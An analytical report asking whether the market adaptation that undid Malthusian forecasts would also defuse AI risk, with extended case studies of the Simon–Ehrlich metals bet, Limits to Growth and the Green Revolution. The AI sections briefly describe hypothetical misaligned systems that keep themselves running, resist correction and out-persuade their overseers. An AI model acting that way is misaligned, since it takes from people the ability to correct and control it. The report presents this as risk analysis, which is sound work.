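# Whether price signals, substitution and innovation defeat AI risk as they defeated Malthusian forecasts

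## The argument that adaptation defeats doom

A Malthusian forecast is a prediction that population or consumption will outrun food or resources and end in collapse. It is named after Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist who published an essay on population in 1798. Later writers predicted that Britain would exhaust its coal and, in the 1960s, that there would be mass famine. These predictions did not come true, and many economists credit markets and invention. Scarcity raised prices, and higher prices gave people a reason to find new supplies, substitutes and better methods. A cornucopian believes that human invention, guided by markets, overcomes resource limits. Since 2023 several writers have applied the cornucopian argument to artificial intelligence (AI), particularly to warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or end the human species.

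### The comparison with Ehrlich

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who argues that a superhumanly intelligent machine would most likely kill everyone, with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who forecast mass famine in 1968. The article points out that world population doubled after Ehrlich wrote while agricultural efficiency tripled, and it concludes that "we can innovate out of resource scarcity". It also argues that believing such warnings does harm. It blames fear of overpopulation for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and predicts that a halt in AI research would kill people whom AI-discovered drugs would have saved. It says almost nothing about how innovation would deal with a dangerous machine. Its arguments about AI itself are that chess, where computers beat people,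 is far tidier than the real world, and that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns. Those are reasons to think the danger is small, but whether they are sound does not depend on what happened to agricultural yields.

The economist Jeffrey Miron argues in *Will AI Destroy the World?* that catastrophic predictions about new technologies "overestimate harms and underestimate adaptation". Most of Miron's examples fit this claim badly. Ken Olsen saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home, Clifford Stoll expected online commerce to fail, Paul Krugman compared the internet to the fax machine, and Steve Ballmer dismissed the iPhone. All four underestimated a technology's importance, which is if anything a reason to take AI more seriously. Miron's one real case of adaptation is the 1960s fear of automation, after which new industries emerged and living standards rose.

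Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, comes closer to describing a mechanism. After listing failed prophecies, including Ehrlich's, Bailey praises OpenAI for releasing weaker versions of its technology first and learning from what goes wrong. Bailey argues that people lack the foresight to be confident that a system is safe before anyone builds it, and quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who asks why anyone should design controls now when future AI systems may fail in new ways. This account describes an adaptive response, meaning any change in behaviour, technology or rules that a problem provokes and that reduces the problem, but prices play no part in it.

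*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay by James Lewis of the Washington think tank CSIS, places AI at the end of a series of panics that includes famine, the population bomb and peak oil. Lewis makes an exception for nuclear war, which he says did threaten human existence, though the dismantling of arsenals has since reduced the threat. The exception is awkward for a cornucopian because government decisions, not rising prices, drove that reduction.

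Writers still compare AI warnings to failed Malthusian forecasts. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) places a former AI company employee's warning next to one of Ehrlich's, and recalls President Carter's remark in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. Proven reserves in the United States alone have grown by 28% since then. But likening AI forecasters to Ehrlich need not lead to reassurance. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) likens them because both extend exponential curves and borrow authority from computation, but does not appeal to adaptation. Recht argues that the forecasts amount to design documents for what AI companies want to build, and that people should be frightened by what those companies want.

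### Malthus, Ehrlich and Simon's reply

Malthus argued that population grows geometrically, multiplying by a fixed factor in each period, while food grows arithmetically, by a fixed amount. If both double in the first twenty-five years and then keep to these patterns, after a century there are sixteen times as many people and five times as much food. Food per head falls below subsistence and population drops sharply. Population then grows until it hits the same limit again, according to the summary of the theory in *Scarce or Abundant?* (Neumayer, 2000).

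Malthus's premises were wrong, although ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a post on a historian's blog, grants that his conclusion must follow from them given unlimited time. New farming methods, trade and investment kept raising output. Malthus also took his rate of population growth from an unusual period, when death rates had begun to fall but birth rates had not. Birth rates later fell too as societies grew richer and better educated, and demographers now expect world population to peak at around 10.5 billion later this century. Markets therefore explain only part of why his forecast failed, because the fall in birth rates had little to do with the price of grain.

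Ehrlich revived the forecast in *The Population Bomb*, which sold three million copies (Demsas, *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, 2026). Its prologue predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" (quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, 2026). Ehrlich was claiming that no adaptation, however vigorous, could arrive in time.

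Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland and the best-known cornucopian, thought this was the central mistake, and in 1980 he bet Ehrlich that the prices of five metals would not rise. Simon had once considered population growth a problem too, and a Hoover Institution essay traces his change of mind to a 1963 book by Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse on the long fall in mineral prices. For Simon, in *Resources and Population*, price defines a resource's economic scarcity, and the tonnage in the ground hardly matters. On this view, human imagination is the ultimate resource.

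In Simon's account, the response to a resource shortage is a loop, which tin can illustrate. Hayek (1945) also used tin in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* to explain what prices do. When a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. This rise is a price signal, a change in price that indicates to buyers and sellers that something has become scarcer or more plentiful and gives them a financial reason to act. A firm that makes cans uses less tin because it costs more, and does not need to know whether a mine has closed.

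People then save the resource and search for new supplies and methods at the same time. Some users turn to substitution, replacing a scarce or harmful thing with another that does the same job, and demand for tin's substitutes spreads the adjustment to what Hayek calls "the substitutes of these substitutes". Neumayer's survey groups the reasons for economists' optimism into four effects of a higher price. Besides substitution, exploring, recycling and mining poorer ores become worthwhile, machinery and other man-made capital replace the resource, and researchers work on getting more output from each ton. Most searchers fail, as Simon concedes, but some eventually succeed, and the new supply or method brings the price down again.

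Simon also concluded that a shortage ultimately leaves people better off than if it had never occurred, because the discoveries remain after it has passed. This process requires institutions that let people profit from a solution. In a passage quoted by the blog MasterResource, Simon said the world's problem was a lack of "political and economic freedom".

### From scarce tin to dangerous machines

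AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction, through misuse or loss of control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. First, people may use AI to do something terrible, deliberately or by accident. In 2022 researchers showed that a system for designing medicines could just as easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The second is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intend. Specifying exactly what one wants is hard, and a system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and to keep that goal. If such a system became a superintelligence, far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, people might be unable to correct it.

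Swoboda and colleagues rewrite three popular arguments against taking this risk seriously as numbered premises. Adaptation is not among the three, but it can take the same form:

1. Growing scarcity set off a loop of higher prices, search and substitution.
2. AI risk sets off the same loop.
3. Where the loop runs, it relieves the problem before the problem becomes a catastrophe.
4. Therefore the loop will relieve AI risk before it becomes a catastrophe.

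The argument depends mainly on premise 2. When tin becomes scarce, every can costs more, and anyone who uses less tin keeps the savings. Nothing comparable happens automatically when an AI model becomes more dangerous. Its developer does not pay more for chips because the model might help a stranger make a pathogen. That harm would fall on people outside the transaction, so the price leaves it out. Economists call such a cost an externality. A defender of premise 2 must therefore identify what else would give developers a reason to reduce the danger. Lost customers, insurance premiums, lawsuits and regulation might do so, but whether any of them is strong enough is an empirical question.

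The argument could also rely on people noticing trouble and acting, without help from prices. This is roughly the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, one of three that Swoboda and colleagues examine. Before a machine could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give it control of resources or weapons, and fail to switch it off, and they could choose otherwise at each point. Swoboda and colleagues accept that these choices exist but doubt that people could rely on the later ones, since a superintelligence would by definition be better than its overseers at planning and persuasion. Their objection doesn't apply to the earlier choices, but people would still need a reason to choose differently at those points.

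Much of the published comparison rests on a weaker argument, that earlier prophets of doom were wrong and so today's are too. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which both did great harm. False alarms support a general rule only if they outnumber ignored dangers, and Alexander knows of nobody who has shown that they do. Pessimists Archive argues that evolution disposed people to see impending doom where there is none. Alexander answers arguments of this type by saying that one can as easily posit a bias towards ignoring what is frightening or expensive to fix. Neumayer, who is critical of the pessimists' calculations, warns that extrapolating from their failures repeats their own error of extrapolating past trends.

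The weaker argument lacks a cause common to the old cases and the new one. Bartha's dissertation *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences* starts from a principle of the philosopher Mary Hesse. An analogy is legitimate when the features the two cases share are causally related, in the familiar case, to the feature one wants to infer, and there is no compelling reason to deny that relation in the new case. Famine forecasts and AI warnings share an alarming tone, but the tone did not make the famine forecasts fail. On Simon's account, they failed because higher prices for food and materials gave people a financial reason to produce more. The analogy therefore holds only as far as AI risk also gives someone a financial reason to reduce it.

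### Five conditions for the loop

This report derives five conditions under which a problem leads to its own solution, based on the steps in Simon's loop and the cases where Neumayer finds that prices fail. Simon never listed these conditions. A problem that does not meet all five may still be solved, for instance by a treaty or a law, but then the credit belongs to whoever brought that about, and the market's record is no guide to the next case.

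1. The harm gives a signal before it is irreversible. Copper grows dearer while there is still copper to mine. The passenger pigeon, by contrast, went extinct "with hardly a ripple in its commercial price", in a line that Neumayer quotes. Prices often miss ecological thresholds, and they reflect only what traders believe. The economist Richard Norgaard pressed this last point hard: to judge whether a low price means abundance or ignorance, one must already know how scarce the resource is. Calm investors would be equally ambiguous evidence about AI.

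2. Someone gains by responding. The can-maker who finds a substitute for tin keeps the saving. Where the harm is an externality, or where anyone may help himself to a resource that nobody owns, whoever holds back bears the cost and others collect the benefit. An AI company that delays a product to make it safer may be in that position.

3. The response is fast enough. Searching takes time, the more so because most searchers fail. Farming societies had that time: their populations grew slowly, as ACOUP explains, and new techniques tended to arrive before the ceiling did. AI could allow much less of it. Swoboda and colleagues describe the possibility, which the mathematician I. J. Good raised in 1965, that a system able to improve itself would become better at improving itself, and so pass human ability in a short time.

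4. The problem does not adapt to the response. Ore does not move when a geologist comes looking for it. A person bent on misusing AI can look for a way round each new safeguard, and a misaligned system might resist correction if it has the motives for self-preservation that Swoboda and colleagues describe. How far real systems behave like that is an empirical question.

5. Errors can be survived and learned from. A dry well costs its investors money and tells the next driller where not to drill. Bailey's case for trial and error depends on mistakes of that size. With a superintelligence, Swoboda and colleagues reply, humanity probably gets one chance, and Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares likewise argue that there is no second try. Releasing weaker systems first is a sensible answer, provided that their faults resemble those of the stronger systems to come. Hanson's remark that future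 systems may fail in new ways, which Bailey quotes with approval, is a reason to doubt that they will.

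## Five metals and the Simon–Ehrlich bet

Julian Simon's bet with Paul Ehrlich tested the loop in which higher prices prompt search and substitution. In 1980 Simon offered to bet $10,000 that raw materials outside government control would not become more expensive in the long run. Opponents could pick the materials and any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted and chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten over ten years. Simon then cut the stake to $1,000, saying that only the principle mattered. The three complained about the cut, which ended up saving them more than $5,000.

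### The terms and the payment

Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021) describes the bet as a futures contract. On paper, Ehrlich's group bought $200 worth of each metal at the prices of 29 September 1980. Ten years later, the two sides would price the same quantities again, adjusting for inflation. If the total had risen, Simon would pay Ehrlich's group the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich's group would pay Simon.

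The real (inflation-adjusted) price of copper, for example, fell by about 24%, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). The $200 of copper in the bet therefore cost Ehrlich about $48 in 1980 dollars.

In September 1990 the whole basket cost $1,003.93, almost exactly what it had cost in 1980. Consumer prices had risen by about 58%, so a basket that kept pace with them would have cost $1,580. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for the difference, $576.07, in October 1990. That is 36% of $1,580, so the basket lost 36% of its real value. Dividing the cheque by the basket's 1980 price gives 57.6%, which overstates the fall because the cheque was in 1990 dollars. Copper's $48 comes to about $76 in 1990 dollars.

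Of the five metals, tin and tungsten each fell in price by more than 60% in real terms, while nickel and chromium ended only slightly cheaper than they began. Tin and tungsten therefore account for roughly two-thirds or more of Ehrlich's loss.

### Tin

Tin rose from $2.28 a pound in 1973 to $8.46 in 1980, according to the US Geological Survey's price history, *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* (2013). Consumer prices nearly doubled in those years, so the real price of tin roughly doubled.

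Users had begun to replace tin before that. Food and drink cans were traditionally made of tin-coated steel. During the 1960s tin rose from $1.01 to $1.64 a pound, while aluminium stayed between about 20 and 25 cents. USGS's *Minerals Yearbook* records a sharp decline in tinplate after 1960 as aluminium and plastics replaced it in drink containers. The price surge of the 1970s gave manufacturers another reason to switch, or to use less tin in each can. It also made new mines more profitable. Prospectors found rich deposits in the Brazilian Amazon, and by the end of the 1980s Brazil, previously a marginal producer, was mining about a quarter of the world's tin.

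For several years the International Tin Council, a body of producing and consuming countries, kept these changes from having their full effect on the price. It stockpiled tin when the price was low and sold it when the price was high. (Simon's offer had excluded materials under government control, so tin was an odd metal for him to accept.) When the recession of 1981–82 cut consumption, the council borrowed from banks and metal traders to keep buying. Wellmer and Kürsten (1992) find that the tin agreements held up the real price until 1985, and that this significantly affected consumption. The supported price gave can-makers a reason to switch to other materials and gave producers outside the council a reason to open mines.

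The council reached its credit limit late in 1985. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin for about three years, and the council dissolved. The average price fell from $5.96 in 1985 to $3.83 in 1986 and was still $3.86 in 1990.

Recession explains some of the early fall in tin's price, but not why it stayed low for the rest of the decade, after the economy had recovered. The lasting causes were aluminium, plastic, Brazilian ore and the end of the price support. Simon's theory predicts changes like the first three, but they worked slowly. Thirteen years passed between the start of the price surge and the low of 1986. Ehrlich would have won a bet on tin alone from 1973 to 1983, because its real price was still about 28% higher at the end.

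Substitution can also raise a metal's price. During the 1980s and 1990s, governments restricted lead because it is poisonous, and solder makers replaced much of it with tin. USGS says this supported tin prices. They switched because of laws, not because lead had become scarce, and lead's price did not reflect the harm those laws addressed.

Tungsten has a simpler history, if the Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* is right. The article, by a former metals trader, attributes the fall in tungsten's price to a flood of exports as China opened its economy and the Soviet Union collapsed. China must have mattered more, because the Soviet Union outlasted the bet by more than a year. On this account, the new supply came from a change of policy in Beijing that had little to do with the price of tungsten.

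### Copper

Copper is a harder case for Simon because the result depends heavily on the starting date. The US price rose from 66 cents a pound in 1978 to $1.01 in 1980. Consumption was at a record, and American copper workers struck for five months. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows argued in a newspaper column that the second oil shock had also raised the price of everything that takes a lot of energy to produce (Meadows, 1991). On this view, Simon made his bet at the top of a boom.

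A recession then began just as world mining capacity was reaching a peak. *Copper* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, reports that the copper price fell by more than half between its 1980 peak and the end of 1984, while production outside the United States went on growing. USGS describes a cycle that had already run once in the 1970s. High prices persuade companies to build mines, which need large investments and take years to develop, so demand may already have fallen by the time they start producing. Prices then stay low for years, companies stop building, and the next shortage follows. By 1989 copper was at $1.31.

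American companies and their workers bore much of the burden of this adjustment. Between March 1981 and January 1983, 28 US mines closed or cut production, and the industry eventually shed more than 28,000 jobs. Kennecott lost over $600 million in four years, and Anaconda went out of business. The surviving companies cut wages, bought better equipment and shut their worst mines, and by 1987 they were profitable again with little federal help. Under the fifth condition, these were errors an industry could survive and learn from, and Anaconda's failure did not endanger anyone's copper supply.

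New methods also helped, although they explain the long run better than the early 1980s. The Adam Smith Institute attributes the fall in copper's price to solvent extraction and electrowinning. In this process, acid dissolves copper out of ore, a solvent separates the copper from the acid, and an electric current deposits it as pure metal. The process made some previously unmined oxide ores worth mining, and by about 2010 it supplied 40% of the refined copper the United States produced from ore. But the average price had already dropped by 28% between 1980 and 1982, and USGS attributes that slump to recession and oversupply.

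On the demand side, optical fibre and satellites replaced copper wire in some uses. Recycling also responds to the price. Dealers value scrap at the price of refined copper minus the cost of processing it, so scrap collectors earn more when copper is expensive.

Copper's 24% fall after inflation may be due to the bet's start in the boom of 1980 as well as to these improvements. The recession cannot explain it, since it was long over by 1990 and the market was tight again. From 1978 to 1988 the price of copper rose by 83% and consumer prices by 81%, so a bet over those ten years would have ended almost level. Before adjustment for inflation, copper rose from $1.01 to $1.23 during the actual bet, and Simon won on it only because other prices rose faster. Several popular accounts wrongly say that every metal fell even before that adjustment.

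Specialists had not foreseen the slump. Resources' *The State of the Copper Industry*, which followed the glut of 1975–77, described a repeat of the 1973–74 price spike by the mid-1980s as quite possible. In 1985 copper cost a third less than in 1980, before adjusting for inflation. So Ehrlich was not alone in expecting metal prices to rise, and people who understood the price mechanism well could still misjudge its timing.

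A later boom was a harder test of how quickly supply responds to prices. From 2003 to 2007 China's copper consumption grew by 60%. World consumption rose by 2.5 million tons a year, but mine production rose by only 1.7 million. Companies added capacity, but USGS concludes that shortages of equipment, labour and power reduced their ability to produce more "at any price". Copper rose from 85 cents a pound to $3.28, yet supply still fell behind for four years. Copper users could tolerate the delay because it cost them money but destroyed nothing they could not replace. A four-year delay would matter much more for a danger that could become irreversible in the meantime.

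### Whether Simon was lucky

To test for luck, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. They put equal sums into the five metals at the start of each period and adjusted the final prices with the consumer price index. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 periods, and the basket gained an average of 10.5% in real terms. He would also have won 59.0% of the 25-year periods. The decade that Simon and Ehrlich bet on was among the 15 worst for the basket.

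*Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy 2020, republished on the website Human Progress) reached the opposite result with the same metals and the same source of prices. It extended the data to 2019 and priced the metals in hours of work, dividing each price by what an American blue-collar worker earned in an hour. It also left out periods that ended while the United States was at war.

| Analysis | Unit of price | Ten-year periods | Simon wins |
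|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Inflation-adjusted dollars | 98 | 38.8% |
| Pooley and Tupy | Hours of work | 110 | 54.2% |
| Pooley and Tupy, war years excluded | Hours of work | 73 | 69.9% |

Each change adds about 15 percentage points in Simon's favor, though the twelve extra years of data may account for a little of the first gain.

Measuring prices in working time instead of inflation-adjusted dollars can change who wins the bet, because wages usually rise faster than consumer prices. Suppose that over ten years a pound of metal goes from $1.00 to $1.15, consumer prices rise by 10%, and the hourly wage goes from $10 to $12. Ehrlich wins in inflation-adjusted dollars because the metal is 4.5% more expensive, but Simon wins in working time because the work needed to buy it falls from 6 minutes to 5 minutes 45 seconds. From 1900 to 2019, the basket's price in plain dollars rose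 about 30-fold and blue-collar hourly pay rose about 236-fold, so the hours of work needed to buy the basket fell by 87%.

Metal prices can legitimately be measured in hours of work or in inflation-adjusted dollars. The price in hours of work shows whether people can afford the metal. It would fall even if mining never improved, so long as workers became more productive at everything else. The price in inflation-adjusted dollars shows whether metal has become harder to get than other goods, which is closer to what Simon and Ehrlich were arguing about, and it is the measure they agreed on.

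The bet's contract supports excluding war years, since it would have been void if the United States had been at war on 24 September 1990. The exclusion also makes sense because military demand can raise prices when mines are no nearer to exhaustion, as it did when copper more than doubled in price between 1914 and 1917. But Pooley and Tupy also count the War on Terror as a war, and it overlapped with the rise in metal prices that China's growth set off after 2003. That rise came from ordinary industrial demand, which Ehrlich expected to make metals scarce, so leaving those years out removes some of the best evidence for his side.

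None of these percentages deserves much weight. The periods overlap (1972–82 and 1973–83 share nine years), so a single boom can decide many of them. The data contain only about eleven separate decades, and winning six or seven of those is close to what chance would produce. Our World in Data considered each metal and decade separately and found that the two men would have won about equally often.

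*Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats the bet as a financial trade in which Simon sold Ehrlich's metals short, and asks what a well-informed investor could have done in 1980. It finds that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen the metals and amounts carefully. The finding concerns Ehrlich's skill as an investor as much as scarcity. In a later bet, in 1996, Simon wagered $1,000 with David South, a professor of forestry, that timber would become cheaper over five years, but Simon conceded after one year.

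Ehrlich's choice of metals does not explain why Simon won. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) uses an index of 42 commodities compiled by the economist David Jacks and finds that Simon would also have won a 1980s bet on all 42.

The longer price record is more informative than any one decade. Our World in Data finds that the real prices of the five metals have fluctuated since 1900 without changing much overall, except perhaps for chromium, which has been more expensive in recent decades. Meanwhile, annual copper output rose 40-fold and nickel output 250-fold. If easily mined ore had been running out faster than miners learned to work poorer ore, this growth should have driven prices up. Prices stayed roughly level, which supports Simon's view that supply can keep up with demand, but not his stronger claim that a shortage eventually leaves a material cheaper than if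 the shortage had never happened.

Kirchner's data are a little less favourable to Simon. He would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet that started in 1900, but by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper in real terms than at the start. Jacks finds a modest upward trend across his 42 commodities since 1950, though it is far from the steep and lasting rise Ehrlich expected.

### *The Limits to Growth* and the missing prices

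Economists had already made Simon's argument against a more formal forecast. In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a team at MIT used the computer model World3 to simulate population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. When past trends continued, the simulated world outgrew its limits within a century, and population and industry then fell abruptly.

The book explains the danger of exponential growth with chromium, which Ehrlich later put in his basket. Known reserves were 775 million tons and the world mined 1.85 million tons a year. At that rate the reserves would last about 420 years. But consumption was growing by 2.6% a year. If C is current consumption, r its growth rate and R the reserve, total use after y years is C(e^(ry) − 1)/r. Setting this equal to R gives the time to exhaustion:

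y = ln(1 + rR/C) / r

With growing consumption, chromium reserves would last 95 years. Five times the reserves would last only 154 years, because annual consumption would be so large by then. The calculation was meant to show that even very large discoveries would add little time.

An economist would object that the formula treats r and R as fixed, when both depend on the price. When chromium becomes more expensive, buyers use less of it and r falls. R rises too, because reserves include only ore that companies can mine at a profit, and a higher price makes more ore profitable. World3 itself tracked a single stock of non-renewable resources, not chromium or any other individual metal. As this stock shrank, the simulated economy had to spend more of its capital on extraction, until too little remained for everything else.

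In 1973, the economists William Nordhaus and Robert Solow centered their criticism on the absence of prices. Nordhaus was writing about *World Dynamics*, the Jay Forrester book from which World3 developed. They argued that without a price system, nothing in such a model could induce people to move from scarce materials to plentiful ones before the scarce ones ran out, so collapse followed from the assumptions. Allen Kneese and Ronald Riker, of the research institute Resources for the Future, told Congress that *The Limits to Growth* had loaded its case by letting population, capital and pollution grow exponentially while technology improved, if at all, only in separate steps.

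In reply to a similar critique from the University of Sussex, the modellers said their opponents were applying "micro reasoning to macro problems". They argued that anyone who said technology would adapt also had to specify which advances would arrive and how they would support continued growth. This was a reasonable demand, and the metals record since then partly meets it. In 1972 nobody could have listed Brazilian tin, optical fibre and solvent extraction as what would relieve scarcity, yet they or something like them arrived.

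Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, later set out a second defence in the column on Simon's bet, arguing that governments, cartels and speculators move prices, so prices are almost no guide to physical scarcity until a resource is nearly gone. Ehrlich held the same view, and compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is going well so far. Tin's history supports the point about cartels. But *The Limits to Growth* had cited the rising prices of mercury and lead as early signs of scarcity, and it is hard to justify accepting prices as evidence only when they rise.

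According to the same argument, Ehrlich should have bet on a physical measure such as ore grade, the share of metal in the mined rock. That bet would have gone no better for him in the 1980s. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the average grade at American copper mines rose from 0.48% to over 0.6%, largely because low prices had closed the mines with the poorest ore. The grade that companies mine also depends on the price, so over a single decade it is not an independent measure of depletion.

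The model's lack of a price mechanism was a serious fault in its treatment of metals. It mattered less for pollution, since factories mostly paid nothing to pollute. Kneese and Riker saw this difference, and in the same testimony they conceded that carbon dioxide might impose fairly firm limits in the long term and that humanity might release some "disastrously virulent substance" on itself.

### The second bet

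After winning, Simon offered to bet again for $20,000. Ehrlich declined to bet on raw materials. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider counter-offered fifteen bets of $1,000 each on trends that they expected to get worse over ten years. Hardly any of these trends had a market price. Ehrlich and Schneider predicted that the world would be warmer in 2002–2004 than in 1992–1994, and that the air would hold more carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide. They also predicted less tropical forest, fewer species, and less cropland, firewood and fish per person. They expected more people to die of AIDS and the gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity to widen.

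Simon refused to bet on any of the fifteen trends. Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes his explanation, which used an analogy with the Olympics. It was as if Simon had predicted that the athletes would perform better, and Ehrlich and Schneider wanted to bet on things like the state of the track. Simon's claim concerned human welfare, which these trends measured at best indirectly. Ehrlich's side suspected that he had lost his nerve. An account that Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever?* says that one purpose of the offer was to show the public that Simon "blusters and asserts" but would not back up his words.

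Simon's analogy fits some of the fifteen. Cropland per person falls when yields rise, because farmers need less land to feed each person, and families who can afford gas or electricity burn less firewood. The analogy does not fit deaths from AIDS, which directly measure human welfare. It also fits carbon dioxide poorly, because any harm the gas does is real even if incomes are rising.

Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak, who are sympathetic to Simon, later checked the outcomes and found he would have lost eleven of the fifteen bets. Kirchner notes that Simon's preferred measures of welfare improved significantly over the same period. Each man could therefore have won a bet of his own choosing. Simon's loop had worked for goods that people buy and sell, but he declined to bet that it would work for the atmosphere.

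## Famine forecasts and the Green Revolution

Because food has a price, unlike the atmosphere, Ehrlich's famine forecast is a fairer test of Simon's loop than the trends Simon refused to bet on. The forecast failed badly. But the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice through Asia and Latin America from the mid-1960s, grew out of research that foundations and governments paid for and gave away. That research began in 1943, twenty-five years before *The Population Bomb* was published.

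### The forecast and the famines

Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and that the world's death rate would rise substantially. In later editions he extended the period to the 1980s. He wrote that he did not see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980, and that he had not yet met anyone familiar with the situation who expected India to be self-sufficient in food by 1971. He removed the second remark from the 1971 edition, after India's food supply suddenly improved. He also endorsed a proposal to end food aid to countries such as India that he thought were beyond saving.

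Ehrlich was right that population would keep growing fast. The world had 3 billion people in 1960, 4 billion in 1974 and 5 billion in 1987, according to *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?* But the death rate fell, from 13 per thousand in 1965–74 to 10 per thousand in 1985–90. Calories per person have risen by about 24% since Ehrlich wrote. The undernourished share of the world's population fell from about 33% to 16% by 2010, but 925 million people were still hungry.

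Famines did occur in the 1970s. These are the estimates of deaths in Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013):

| Famine | Midpoint | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, 1979 | 1,605,000 | 1,210,000–2,000,000 |
| Bangladesh, 1974 | 1,000,000 | 500,000–1,500,000 |
| Ethiopia, 1972–75 | 350,000 | 200,000–500,000 |
| Maharashtra (India), 1972–73 | 130,000 | one estimate |
| West African Sahel, 1969–74 | 50,500 | 0–101,000 |
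| Somalia, 1974–75 | 20,000 | one estimate |

The midpoints add up to about 3.2 million, less than 2% of even 200 million. The war in Biafra, which ended in 1970, caused another famine that killed perhaps 750,000. In 2009 Ehrlich suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968, but that figure covers four decades, and he had forecast as many deaths in a single decade.

The decline is larger over a longer period. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, which covers famines that killed more than 100,000 people, puts deaths at about 130 million between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. The decline may not last, since famine has recently killed as many people in five years as in all of 1990–2000.

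Better harvests explain only part of this, because several of the worst famines did not come from a general shortage of food. In Bangladesh's 1974 famine, for example, food per person had not fallen. One explanation is that floods led people to expect a shortage, so households and traders hoarded grain and prices soared. Price differences between regions also widened, which suggests that grain was not moving to where it was most expensive. The expectation of high prices kept supply off the market, whereas in Simon's loop high prices draw supply in.

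Governments could also prevent deaths when harvests failed. During the Maharashtra drought, a public works programme employed as many as 5 million people, who could then afford to buy food. The economist Jean Drèze concluded that the programme averted a famine, while the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna estimated that 130,000 people died. Our World in Data attributes most modern famines to war, oppression and bad policy. It attributes part of the fall in famine deaths to fewer wars and more democracies.

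### Short stems and heavy fertiliser

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall. Fertiliser makes their heads of grain heavier, so the stems tend to topple (called lodging). This limited how much fertiliser a farmer could usefully apply. Semi-dwarf varieties have short, stiff stems that hold up a heavy head. They also put more of their energy into grain and less into stalk and leaves. High-yielding varieties typically produce at least 50% more than traditional ones from the same inputs, and even more with extra fertiliser. Farmers adopted them fastest where they had irrigation.

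The wheat came from a Rockefeller Foundation programme set up in Mexico in 1943 and led by the American plant scientist Norman Borlaug. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) describes its history. Breeders first worked on resistance to leaf rust, a fungal disease, and released a resistant variety in 1948. They started on semi-dwarf plants in the mid-1950s, and Mexican yields rose during that decade. Borlaug took semi-dwarf seed to India in 1963. India released two of the Mexican varieties to farmers in 1965, and Pakistan released others at about the same time. By 1970 farmers had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat in India, Pakistan, Nepal and Bangladesh. By 1977–78 the area had doubled to about two-thirds of those countries' wheat land.

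India's average wheat yield rose from roughly 0.9 tonnes a hectare in the mid-1960s to about 1.3 tonnes in the early 1970s. Pakistan's rose from roughly 0.9 to nearly 1.2.

Rice followed a similar course. The International Rice Research Institute, founded in the Philippines in 1960, bred the semi-dwarf variety IR8 within a few years, drawing on decades of breeding in Japan and Taiwan. The first semi-dwarf rices would have suited only about 35% of India's irrigated and rain-fed rice land. Breeders then added resistance to local pests and diseases, and later generations covered more than 80%.

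### Who paid, and what prices did

The Ford and Rockefeller Foundations and national aid agencies paid for the international research centres. From 1971 many of these donors worked through CGIAR, which had a budget of $349 million in 1998. National governments paid for their own breeding programmes, which produced most of the new varieties, often bred from the centres' plants. The donors had both humanitarian and strategic motives. The United States was being drawn into war in Indochina and feared that rural poverty would bring revolutions elsewhere in Asia and in Latin America.

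Private companies bred few of the Green Revolution's new varieties. Evenson and Gollin (2001), in *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century*, counted more than 8,000 modern varieties of eleven crops released between 1965 and 1998. Companies bred fewer than 5% of them, all hybrid maize, sorghum or millet. Farmers have to buy hybrid seed again each year because its offspring yield less. Wheat and rice breed true, so farmers could save seed or give it to neighbours, and a company would have struggled to sell them more. Farmers and consumers gained from the new wheat, but its breeders could not have collected much of that gain. This fails the second condition for Simon's loop, that someone gains by responding. Earlier colonial research programmes had concentrated on crops, such as sugar, that industry or consumers in Europe would pay for.

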